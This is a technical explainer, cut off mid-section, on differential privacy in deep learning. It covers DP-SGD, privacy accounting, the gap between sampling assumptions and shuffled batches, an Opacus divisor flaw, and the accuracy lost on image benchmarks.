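# Differential privacy applied to gradients and images in deep learning: what it costs in accuracy and why it does not protect the model

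## What does differential privacy promise when a neural network is trained?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical condition on computations that use personal data. It requires the output to be almost as likely whether or not one person's data, or some other fixed unit of data, was included. Meeting this condition requires random noise. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006 for statistical databases, and it has since spread well beyond them. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) lists uses that include the US Census Bureau's figures on commuting and the word suggestions on Google's phone keyboard.

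In deep learning, differential privacy usually adds noise to the gradients, the correction signals from which a neural network learns. Some researchers instead add noise to the image pixels before training. Both methods reduce accuracy. They protect the privacy of the people in the data but don't stop anyone from obtaining the trained network.

### How a network learns, and what its numbers give away

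A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and ends with a probability for each class. To train it, engineers feed it labelled examples and compute a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers move away from the labels. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way, then repeats:

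$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \tau \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ denotes the weights, τ is the step size, and each pair (x, y) is an example and its label. Stochastic gradient descent, the commonly used version, computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

The trained weights are therefore the starting weights plus a long sum of contributions from individual examples, and some of those examples can be recovered from the weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 language models. Memorisation varied widely from book to book, but two of Meta's larger models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few.

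A single gradient can reveal even more. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes y = w·x + b, where x is the input, w the neuron's weights and b a constant called the bias. By the chain rule, the gradient for b equals the gradient for y, and the gradient for w equals that number times x. Anyone who has both gradients can therefore recover x by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. If the bias gradient is 0.2 and the weight gradient is (0.1, 0.18, 0), the input was (0.5, 0.9, 0). *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) gives this derivation, which needs only one neuron with a nonzero bias gradient. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that if a network consists of fully connected layers of such neurons, its gradients uniquely determine a single input, whatever the loss function.

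Averaging over a batch weakens the attack, because the division then returns a mixture of the inputs that activated the neuron (*Cutting Through Privacy*, 2025). Image networks also rarely begin with a fully connected layer, so attackers instead search for an image whose gradient matches the one they observed. Zhu, Liu and Han used this method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) to recover images pixel by pixel, although people had assumed for years that gradients were safe to share.

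That assumption mattered because of federated learning, in which participants keep their data and exchange model updates. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name and its usual form. In each round, a server sends the current weights to a random fraction of the participating devices. Each device trains on its own data and sends back either one gradient or the result of many local steps. The server then averages what it receives, counting devices with more examples more heavily. Taking many local steps instead of sending one gradient cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

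McMahan and colleagues argued that sending updates instead of the data itself helps privacy because an update never contains more information than the raw data, generally contains much less, and need not be stored. These points are true but guarantee little. A footnote in the same paper notes that if a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the nonzero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Keeping data on users' devices limits who holds it but does not quantify what the updates disclose. DP was designed to quantify that disclosure.

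### The definition, read in numbers

Releasing only totals does not by itself protect individuals. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a medical database that answers two questions: how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Both questions concern large groups, but subtracting one answer from the other shows whether X has the trait. If each answer includes enough random error, the difference reveals very little about X.

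The definition makes "enough" precise. Two datasets are neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A randomised computation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

When A is a training procedure, the output is the sequence of noisy gradients, or the weights computed from them. Epsilon and delta form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy. They describe the procedure and the noise in it, so nobody can determine them by inspecting a finished network.

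Ignoring delta, epsilon limits the ratio between the probability of an outcome with a given record in the data and its probability without that record. At epsilon 0 the ratio is 1, so the output is perfectly private but useless because it cannot depend on the data. At epsilon 1 an outcome can be up to about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it, and at epsilon 8 up to about 2,980 times as likely.

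The same inequality limits anyone who tries to guess whether a record was in the data. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal state it as a constraint on the guesser's two error rates, false alarms and misses, which cannot both be small when epsilon is small. If the record is in the data with probability one half, and delta is negligible, the constraint gives a ceiling on the share of correct guesses:

| Epsilon | Largest ratio (e^ε) | Ceiling on correct guesses |
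|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers report results at the values in the last four rows, because they span the range in common use. Analysts typically keep ε below 1 for plain statistics, such as the mean of a column, but deep learning usually allows values up to 10, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023).

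As the table shows, an epsilon of 8 guarantees almost nothing in the worst case when a record is equally likely to be present in the training data or absent from it. The limit is stricter for an attacker who must keep false alarms rare. An attacker who may wrongly flag only 1 absent record in 10,000 can correctly identify at most about 30% of the present ones at epsilon 8. These limits also allow for unlimited computing power and the most exposed record possible, so a real attack may fall far short of them, and only experiments can show by how much.

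Practitioners disagree about how much of a problem the choice of ε is. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that the field now has enough guidance, and that complaints about the choice harm users by discouraging people from using DP at all. That may well be good advice for someone choosing between a weak guarantee and none, but ε = 8 still allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 3,000 (e^8).

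Delta is an allowance for failure. In the worst case, a procedure could expose each record outright with probability delta, which for n records means n times delta exposures on average. The usual advice is therefore to keep delta well below 1/n. Mokhtari and colleagues use the largest power of ten that does not exceed 1/n. For EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs with 35,126 training images, that gives a delta of 10⁻⁵, which is below 1/n but not well below it, and a worst-case average of 0.35 exposed records. The common noise mechanisms do not fail in this all-or-nothing way. When they miss the stated epsilon, they still satisfy a somewhat larger one.

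### How much noise it takes

The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the most that one protected unit can change the computed quantity. A count has sensitivity 1 because one more record raises it by at most 1. A sum of unrestricted numbers has no finite sensitivity because the extra number could be arbitrarily large. The gradient of a neural network generally has either no finite sensitivity or one that nobody can compute. Clipping solves this by scaling the gradient down whenever its length exceeds a set bound.

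The Laplace mechanism is the standard tool for releasing a single number. It adds noise from a distribution that peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by epsilon. Adding or removing one record shifts the peak of the output distribution by at most the sensitivity, which changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The mechanism therefore satisfies the definition with delta equal to zero, known as pure DP. A hospital that publishes a patient count at epsilon 0.5 would add noise of scale 2, so the published count would be off by 2 patients on average.

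The Gaussian mechanism draws the noise from a normal distribution and needs a delta above zero. In its classical form the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{S\,\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where S is the sensitivity. For epsilon 0.5 and delta 10⁻⁵, the logarithm of 125,000 is about 11.7, the square root comes to about 4.84, and division by 0.5 gives noise of about 9.7 times the sensitivity. The proof behind this formula covers only epsilon below 1. Ponomareva and colleagues point to later versions for larger values, and most neural networks need those.

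For a single count, Gaussian noise is the worse choice, since Laplace noise at the same epsilon has a standard deviation of only 2.8. Gaussian noise is better when the output has many entries, because the two kinds of noise are scaled to different measures of sensitivity. Laplace noise is scaled to the sum of the absolute changes in all entries, and Gaussian noise to the straight-line length of the change. If one example can shift each of a million gradient entries by 1, the sum is 1,000,000 and the length is 1,000, so the standard deviation per entry is about 2.8 million for Laplace noise and about 9,700 for Gaussian noise. DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, therefore uses Gaussian noise.

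### How guarantees combine

Training consults the data thousands of times, and every consultation spends budget. Under basic composition the epsilons add up and so do the deltas. A thousand steps at epsilon 0.5 and delta 10⁻⁵ would come to epsilon 500 and delta 0.01, which is no protection at all. Better accounting methods prove much smaller totals for the same noise, and private deep learning depends on them. (When each computation uses a separate part of the data, nothing adds up, and the total is just the largest single epsilon and delta.)

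Post-processing a differentially private output does not weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the original data again. If the gradients are private, so are the weights computed from them and the predictions computed from those weights. An attacker cannot weaken the bound with cleverer methods, faster computers or other databases.

This holds only after the noise has been added, so it matters who adds it. In central DP, a trusted organisation sees the raw data, or in federated learning the raw updates, and adds noise before releasing anything. In local DP, each participant's own device adds the noise. Any two possible inputs, however different, must then produce nearly indistinguishable outputs, which usually reduces accuracy far more. Distributed DP is a compromise in which every device adds a little noise and a cryptographic protocol or sealed hardware lets the server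 see only the total. If local DP needs noise of size 1 on each of n devices, distributed DP typically needs only 1/√n on each, according to Ponomareva and colleagues, which is a hundredth with 10,000 devices.

The guarantee weakens when one person contributes more than one record. Under pure DP, epsilon for a person with k records is k times as large, because removing the records one at a time multiplies the permitted ratio by e^ε at each removal. This property is called group privacy. The guarantee weakens further when delta is above zero, because delta grows by a factor of k·e^(kε). Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with at most 20 examples per user, and an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻²⁴ for each example. For a whole user, delta rises to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ and epsilon to 40, which permits a ratio of about 2.4 × 10¹⁷.

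An epsilon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit of data it applies to. CheXpert, a standard collection of chest X-rays, holds 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about three and a half each. Record-level DP on such a collection protects a single X-ray, while user-level DP protects everything a patient contributed. When the noise is added to pixels, the guarantee typically covers only a chosen number of pixels within one image. All three guarantees can be reported as "epsilon 1". Even for the same unit and epsilon, a definition in which neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record is about twice as strong as one in which they differ by adding or removing a record. The US standards agency NIST has published guidelines for judging such claims, with software vendors in mind who might promise that re-identification is impossible.

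### What falls outside the guarantee

Dwork and Roth illustrate the main limit of DP with the example of a smoker. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that a certain man smokes raises his premiums. He may well be worse off, though the finding may also lead him to quit. By the standard of DP, the study has not leaked his information, because its conclusion would have been the same without him.

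Differential privacy (DP) allows a model to learn general facts, such as "smoking causes cancer." For an image classifier, the equivalent is what the members of a class look like. A network must learn the typical appearance of an enlarged heart on an X-ray to be useful to a radiologist. A picture of a typical class member is therefore not a privacy breach in itself. It is more troubling when all the examples of a class come from one person, because the typical member then looks like that person.

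Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a way of producing such pictures. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced them in 2014 as a contest between two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives an image x and returns the probability that it is real. Their objectives are opposed:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

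Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better tell real images from generated ones and updating the generator to produce images that the discriminator is more likely to classify as real. In the ideal case, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than assign every image a probability of one half of being real.

The generator never receives a real image and learns only from gradients that pass through the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a possible advantage, because the training data is not copied directly into the generator's weights. But it also means that an attacker with a network that already recognises real images can use it to train a generator without having the data.

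DP training protects only the training data, by limiting what the model's weights and predictions reveal about it. The trainer still has to secure their own copy of the data and control who can access it. DP training also does not protect the inputs that people later send to the finished model. Ponomareva and colleagues mention a model that only changes the style of a picture. Its output is as sensitive as the original picture, no matter how private the training was.

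DP training does not keep the model secret. The definition assumes that the adversary has the output, which in training is the weights. Mokhtari and colleagues count it as a benefit that the owner can release a privately trained model publicly without further privacy concerns. If a thief copied the weights from a hospital's server, the privacy guarantee to the patients would still hold, but the hospital's model would no longer be secret.

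## How is noise added to gradients during training?

In joint training, each participant can add noise to its own updates before sending them. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (Shokri and Shmatikov, 2015) described a way to do this, but it measured privacy loss separately for each weight, and the total for a whole network is very large. DP-SGD, published a year later, is for a single trainer who holds all the data, and it bounds the size of each example's whole gradient.

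### The 2015 protocol

Shokri and Shmatikov wanted institutions such as hospitals, which often may not pool patient records, to train a network together. The participants agree on the network's design and its task, and a server keeps a shared copy of the weights. In each round a participant does the following:

1. It downloads some or all of the shared weights, starting with those that have changed most often, and overwrites its own copies.
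2. It trains on its own data for one epoch, which is a full pass through that data.
3. It subtracts the old weights from the new ones. Shokri and Shmatikov call each difference a gradient, although it sums up many small training steps.
4. It goes through the weights in random order and selects those whose change exceeds a threshold, up to an agreed fraction of all weights.
5. It truncates each selected change to a fixed range, from −γ to γ.
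6. It adds Laplace noise to each truncated change and uploads the result, which the server adds to the shared weight.

Uploading only a few changes reduces accuracy only slightly. Shokri and Shmatikov tested this without noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Their convolutional network, a type that slides small filters across the image, reached 98.71% accuracy when participants shared 1% of their weights, compared with 93.16% when participants trained alone.

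The choice of which changes to upload also reveals something about the data, because a change exceeds the threshold only if the data made it large. Shokri and Shmatikov therefore used the sparse vector technique, which adds noise to the threshold and to each change before comparing them. Only the changes a participant uploads use up its privacy budget; failed comparisons use none.

### A separate budget for every weight

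Each participant has a budget of ε per epoch and divides it equally among its c uploads. Of each share, 8/9 pays for the noisy comparison and 1/9 for the uploaded value. (The pseudocode prints 2/9 for the value, but a factor of 2 in its noise formula brings the cost back to 1/9.)

In the experiments γ was 0.001, so truncated changes ranged from −0.001 to 0.001, a span of 0.002. With a privacy budget of 1 per upload, 1/9 goes to the value itself, so the Laplace noise needs a scale of 0.002 ÷ (1/9) = 0.018, which is 18 times the largest change a participant may upload.

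Shokri and Shmatikov plotted their accuracy results against the privacy budget per weight, from 0.001 to 100. But a single training image can influence every weight, so the guarantee for that image has to cover all the uploads together. The MNIST network has 105,506 weights. If all of them are uploaded with a budget of 1 each, basic composition gives an epsilon of 105,506 for one epoch. The guarantee then allows the image to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^105,506, a number with more than 45,000 digits. Tighter general-purpose composition theorems would still leave an epsilon of about 50,000, and every further epoch adds to it.

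Uploading fewer weights lowers the total epsilon, but uploading even 0.1% of them means 106 uploads and a total epsilon of 106. To get a total epsilon of 1 while uploading all the weights, the participant would need to add noise with a scale of about 1,900 to changes no larger than 0.001.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) makes the same objection and puts the total privacy loss per participant on MNIST at more than several thousand. It also notes that the 2015 method based its noise on an estimate of the sensitivity, although a hard limit was possible. The 2015 pseudocode shows the problem. It adds noise to the untruncated change and truncates afterwards, so one record could shift the value by far more than the 0.002 that the noise allows for. The text of the 2015 paper describes the safe order, with truncation first.

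### DP-SGD, step by step

Abadi and colleagues assumed a trusted trainer with all the data in one place. DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, where it is easy to limit how far one example can move the weights. Training normally and adding noise to the finished weights would be simpler, but nobody has a useful limit on how far one example can move the final weights of a deep network, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model.

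At each step, every one of the N training examples enters the batch with probability q, independently of the others, so the expected batch size is B = qN. For each example in the batch, the trainer computes the gradient g of the loss and clips it to length C:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max\left(1,\; \lVert g_i \rVert / C\right)}$$

The trainer then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, and divides by the expected batch size:

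$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here σ is the noise multiplier, so the noise on each entry has standard deviation σC. Finally the weights move a step of size τ against the noisy gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \tau\, \tilde g$$

The random sampling reduces the privacy loss of each step, because any given example is left out of most steps and an attacker does not know which ones. If a step with a fixed batch has an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, including each example with probability 0.01 reduces epsilon to about 0.0065 and delta to 10⁻⁷. Under basic composition, a thousand such steps have a total epsilon of about 6.5, instead of 500.

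Computing a separate gradient for each example is inconvenient because ordinary software computes only the gradient of the whole batch. Engineers often clip that batch average for reasons unrelated to privacy, but this would not limit each example's influence enough. One extreme example could set the direction of the average, and removing it could move the clipped average by up to 2C, where C is the clipping limit. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging limits the movement to C/B, where B is the batch size. For a batch of 600, this limit is 1,200 times smaller.

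With C = 4, clipping shortens a gradient of length 10 to length 4 and keeps its direction. The sum of the clipped gradients then has a sensitivity of C, however many weights the network has. If C is too low, the average of the clipped gradients may point in a very different direction from the true average, but raising C increases the noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Computing that median uses the data, so it also reduces privacy somewhat.

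The noise is Gaussian because Laplace noise would normally have to be far larger for a gradient with so many entries. *LAP2* (Mohammady, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for Laplace noise more tightly under this kind of clipping, and in the paper's tests Laplace noise performs about as well as Gaussian noise.

The noise added in a single step can be larger than the averaged gradient. In one of their MNIST experiments, Abadi and colleagues used batches of 600, a noise multiplier of 4 and a clipping bound of 4 for each of two layers. Each entry of the summed gradient then receives noise with standard deviation 16, or about 0.027 after dividing by 600. Over roughly 70,000 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 7, while the averaged gradient has a length of at most 5.7. The network still learns because the gradients of successive steps tend to point in similar directions, while the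 noise points in a new random direction each time and largely cancels out.

The weight update needs no further protection because it is post-processing of the noisy gradient. A trainer can therefore use any gradient-based optimiser. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the weights, and even against one who controls all the other training data.

Most trainers publish only the final weights, but hiding the intermediate steps does not improve the privacy guarantee in general, according to a proof cited in *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Proving a smaller epsilon requires further assumptions, for instance about the shape of the loss.

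### How the privacy loss adds up

To add up the cost of thousands of steps, Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant. It starts from the privacy loss of a single outcome o. This is the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome is with a given record in the data than without it:

$$c(o) = \ln \frac{P[A(D) = o]}{P[A(D') = o]}$$

The privacy losses of successive steps add up. Basic composition adds up the worst-case loss at every step. In practice, most steps reveal very little, and some have a negative loss, which means that their output makes the wrong answer look more likely to an attacker. The total loss over thousands of steps is therefore almost always far below the sum of the worst cases.

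To find out how far below, the moments accountant computes the following quantity for a range of positive numbers λ:

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda c(o)}\right]$$

The larger λ is, the more weight this gives to rare large losses. The values for single steps can simply be added, even though each step depends on the results of the earlier ones. Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, then limits the chance that the total loss exceeds ε:

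$$\delta = \min_{\lambda}\; e^{\alpha_{\text{total}}(\lambda) - \lambda \varepsilon}$$

For DP-SGD the calculation needs only one dimension. The noise is the same in all directions, so only the direction of the extra example's gradient matters. Measured in units of C, the noisy sum along this direction follows a normal distribution around 0 if the example is absent from the data. If the example is present, the distribution centres on 1 with probability q and on 0 otherwise. Comparing the two cases gives, for small q, a cost per step of roughly

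$$\alpha(\lambda) \approx \frac{q^2 \lambda (\lambda + 1)}{\sigma^2}$$

Halving the sampling rate therefore cuts this cost to a quarter.

Abadi and colleagues give an example with a sampling rate of 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4, a delta of 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, or 100 epochs. The rough formula gives a total of 0.0625·λ(λ+1), and the best choice of λ, about 13, yields an epsilon of about 1.8. Exact numerical integration gives 1.26. The strong composition theorem, the best general result until then, gives 9.34 for the same run. With the same noise, exact integration therefore lowers the permitted ratio from about 11,400 to 3.5.

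The gap widens as training continues. After 40,000 steps, the strong composition theorem gives 24.22 and the moments accountant gives 2.55. The moments accountant's figure grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps only double it.

Later work has lowered the totals further. Rényi differential privacy, developed at about the same time, bases a separate definition of privacy on essentially the same quantity, α(λ). Researchers have since found a tighter formula for converting it into epsilon and delta, which lowers epsilon in the 10,000-step example from 1.26 to about 1.04. Newer software often tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss, which preserves more information than a set of moments. For another example with 10,000 steps, a noise multiplier of 0.5 and a delta of 10⁻⁶, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues,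 2024) reports an upper bound on epsilon of 3.43 from Rényi accounting and 1.96 from the full distribution.

A privacy accountant includes only the computations reported to it. Trainers usually try several batch sizes, step sizes and clipping bounds before choosing, and every trial on the private data adds to the privacy loss. The losses from all the trials can be added up, although Abadi and colleagues point to methods that give a smaller total when only the best result matters. They also fixed the number of steps and the privacy parameters in advance, because choosing them in response to earlier results can invalidate the usual calculation.

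### When the code shuffles and the proof samples

All these totals hold only if the code does what the proof describes, and small differences can matter. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a flaw in the textbook method of generating Laplace noise. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the method can never produce certain values, and which values it misses depends on the true answer. A few queries can be enough to break the guarantee.

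A more common mismatch between the proof and most software is in how batches are formed. The proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example is selected independently at each step. Most software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, so every example appears exactly once per epoch. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged this difference in 2016, writing that shuffling is used in practice for efficiency and that they assumed independent selection to make the analysis easier.

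Shuffling has practical advantages over Poisson sampling. Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, but some chips require fixed sizes and some software has to recompile whenever the size changes. It also needs fast access to random examples, which is hard to provide when the dataset does not fit in memory. According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), researchers often shuffle in state-of-the-art implementations but report privacy guarantees as though they had used Poisson sampling.

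Chua and colleagues showed how wrong such a report can be. They compared the two methods over a single epoch of 10,000 steps with a delta of 10⁻⁶:

| Noise multiplier | Epsilon with Poisson sampling | Epsilon with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

In the first row, a trainer would report a permitted ratio of about 7 when the true worst case is above 59,000. Leaving the data in a fixed order would give an epsilon of about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy. In the second row, the reported epsilon is too small by a factor of at least 8, but both values are low enough to count as strong privacy.

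Shuffling does worse because the batches have a fixed size. If an attacker knows every record except one, the batch with the unknown record contains one fewer known record than the others, which can reveal its position. The attacker can then concentrate on that batch. With Poisson sampling, records enter batches independently, so the known records give no information about where the unknown one is. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) also identifies shuffling's dependence between rounds as the main difference between the methods.

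For a sufficiently large epsilon, though, shuffling has the smaller delta of the two. The figures in the table also describe a deliberately constructed worst case, so audits of real models are needed to measure how much an attacker gains in practice.

Chua and colleagues avoid this mismatch in *Scalable DP-SGD* by fixing a maximum batch size somewhat above the expected one. If Poisson sampling selects too many examples, they drop some at random, and if it selects too few, they add dummy examples with zero weight. A small correction to the privacy calculation accounts for the dropped examples. Models trained this way were about as accurate as models trained on shuffled batches with the same noise. For a strong guarantee, Poisson sampling performed better, because shuffling needs more noise to actually reach the same epsilon. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026)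 reports that many large-scale implementations still use shuffled batches for efficiency.

### Dividing by the wrong number

In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (May 2026), Wang, Cui and colleagues reported a different mismatch, which affects even code that samples correctly. The usual proof covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients, but most implementations then divide that sum by a batch size. People had treated this division as harmless post-processing, which it is if the divisor is the same for both neighbouring datasets. But if the code calculates the divisor from the size of the dataset, adding one record slightly changes the amount of noise left after the division, which gives a clue to whether the record is there.

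This can happen in Opacus, Meta's software library for DP-SGD. Recent versions divide the noisy gradient sum by the expected batch size, rounded down to a whole number. Wang and colleagues consider datasets of 140,199 and 140,200 records with a sampling rate of 0.005. The expected batch sizes are 700.995 and 701, which round down to 700 and 701, so the noise differs by about 0.14%. One model they examined has 1,485,217 weights, so each step produces that many noisy numbers. From that many samples of pure noise, an attacker could estimate the standard deviation to within about 0.06%, and far more precisely over 200 steps.

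At this sampling rate, adding one example changes the rounded divisor for only one dataset size in 200. For the other 199, the divisor stays the same and the usual guarantee holds.

Wang and colleagues express the correction in error rates for a single step, so there is no new epsilon to replace the old one. They consider an attacker who misses half of the records that are present. In some cases the old analysis guaranteed that this attacker would wrongly flag more than 40% of absent records, but the corrected analysis lowers that guaranteed minimum to below 20%. If delta is negligible, error rates of 50% and 40% require an epsilon of at least 0.22, and rates of 50% and 20% require at least 0.92. They also cite an earlier audit of Opacus by Cebere and colleagues, which found leakage equivalent to an epsilon of about 2.5 on a small dataset where the software reported about 1.2, but found the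 reported values accurate on large datasets.

Their own experiments also used tiny datasets, of four and five images. They ran single training steps of four published methods with a noise multiplier of 10, and all four leaked more than their stated guarantee allowed. Testing larger sets would have taken too much computation, so they calculated limits on the guarantee instead. At the full size of MNIST, the three methods that divide by the expected batch size still gave noticeably weaker guarantees than claimed. The fourth, which divides by the actual batch size, stayed close to its claim. The gap between the claimed and actual guarantees grows with the number of weights. For methods that divide by the expected batch size, it shrinks as the dataset grows.

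If the guarantee for one step is unsound, the total for a full run has no valid proof either, though the total may still be numerically correct. The attack is also narrow, because the noise reveals only the size of the dataset, which helps only an attacker who already knows that size to within one record. Differential privacy is supposed to hold against such an attacker, so the error is real, but it is much less alarming than a leak of the images themselves.

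Wang and colleagues count the original DP-SGD algorithm among those affected because they take its divisor to be the sampling rate times the dataset size. The division becomes post-processing again if the trainer sets both the sampling rate and the divisor in advance, without reference to the exact number of records. Opacus can also skip the division, and the trainer can then compensate with a smaller step size.

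## How much accuracy does gradient noise cost, and what reduces the loss?

Noise makes each training step less accurate, and the privacy budget limits the number of steps. Together these can greatly reduce an image classifier's accuracy. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports 56.4% accuracy for a network trained with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. This type of network exceeds 95% without privacy. Starting from a network already trained on public images removes most of the loss, although researchers disagree about whether the result should count as private.

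### Noise against signal

After the division by the batch size B, the noise on each entry of the gradient has standard deviation σC/B, where σ is the noise multiplier and C the clipping bound. Independent noise in d entries has a length of about √d times the noise in one entry, so for a network with d parameters

$$\text{noise length} \approx \frac{\sigma C \sqrt{d}}{B}, \qquad \text{gradient length} \le C$$

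With a million parameters and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise has a length of 0.98C for batches of 1,024 and 0.061C for batches of 16,384. The examples' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel, so their average is usually much shorter than C, and the ratio of noise to average gradient is therefore higher than 0.98 or 0.061.

Large networks do better under DP-SGD than many researchers expected from the way the noise grows with network size. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters by De and colleagues' formula, although they write that it grows in proportion to the number. But almost all of this noise is at right angles to the gradient. Along the gradient, the noise stays at σC/B, about a thousandth of C in the first example, however many parameters the network has. The noise at right angles still does harm wherever the loss curves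 steeply. Even so, Abadi and colleagues found that widening their network did not lower its accuracy, and De and colleagues' 40-layer network beat their 16-layer one at every epsilon from 2 upwards.

Clipping causes a different kind of error. If nine examples each have a gradient of +1 for some weight and a tenth has −20, the average is −1.1. Clipping at 1 changes the average to +0.8, so the weight moves the wrong way. Raising the clipping bound C to 20 would correct the direction but make the noise 20 times larger. In practice, a low bound seems to work better. De and colleagues cite experiments in which a wide range of small bounds gave nearly the best accuracy when the step size was adjusted to match, which suggests that noise reduces accuracy more than clipping does.

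### What a larger batch costs

Larger batches reduce the noise in the average, but they also use each example more often. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, give a rule of thumb for T steps on N examples:

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{B\sqrt{T}}{\sigma N}$$

The rule shows how epsilon scales but not its actual value. For the example of Abadi and colleagues with 10,000 steps, it gives 0.25 where their accountant gives 1.26. By this rule, going from batches of 1,024 to 16,384 multiplies epsilon by 16. To get back to the old epsilon, the trainer must either take 256 times fewer steps or raise the noise multiplier 16-fold, which cancels the whole gain. Solving the rule for σ and inserting it into the noise length gives a ratio of noise to clipping bound of roughly

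$$\frac{\sqrt{dT}}{\varepsilon N}$$

Changing the batch size does not reduce the noise, but adding data does. Ten times as many examples allow a tenth of the noise at the same epsilon.

Large batches still help because, when the noise multiplier is low, raising it reduces epsilon by more than the rule predicts. In the comparison of sampling methods by Chua and colleagues, raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 1.3 lowered the bound on epsilon from 1.96 to 0.031, a factor of 63 rather than the predicted 2.6. A trainer who starts with a low multiplier can therefore increase the batch size and the multiplier together, which keeps the noise in the average the same and makes epsilon much smaller. A larger batch also gives a steadier estimate of the true gradient.

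Abadi and colleagues found that the best batch size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was roughly the square root of the number of training examples. That would be about 220 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but their own CIFAR-10 experiments needed batches of 2,000 or more. De and colleagues used batches of 16,384, about a third of the training set.

### From 2016 to 2022

On MNIST, Abadi and colleagues reached 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy at epsilons of 0.5, 2 and 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, where they reached 67%, 70% and 73% at epsilons of 2, 4 and 8, compared with 80% for the same procedure without noise. The best networks of the time scored about 96.5%. Training the convolutional layers beforehand on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs which they treated as public, helped them reach their CIFAR-10 results.

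De and colleagues trained entirely on CIFAR-10 and still did better at an epsilon of 8. They started from a standard 40-layer network and added one technique at a time, measuring accuracy on 5,000 images they had set aside:

| Technique added | Accuracy at epsilon 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 instead of 256 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% |
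| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Weight averaging | 79.7% |

Most image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using their average and spread across the batch. One image then affects the gradients of all the others, so clipping no longer limits its influence. Group normalisation avoids this by rescaling within a single image. Weight standardisation similarly rescales the network's filters.

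The altered copies are random crops and mirror images. Ordinary training uses one altered copy of each image per step, but doing this under DP-SGD lowered accuracy, probably because it makes the gradients more variable. Clipping each copy's gradient separately would multiply the privacy loss. De and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of each image's 16 copies and clipped the average, so each image still contributes only one clipped gradient.

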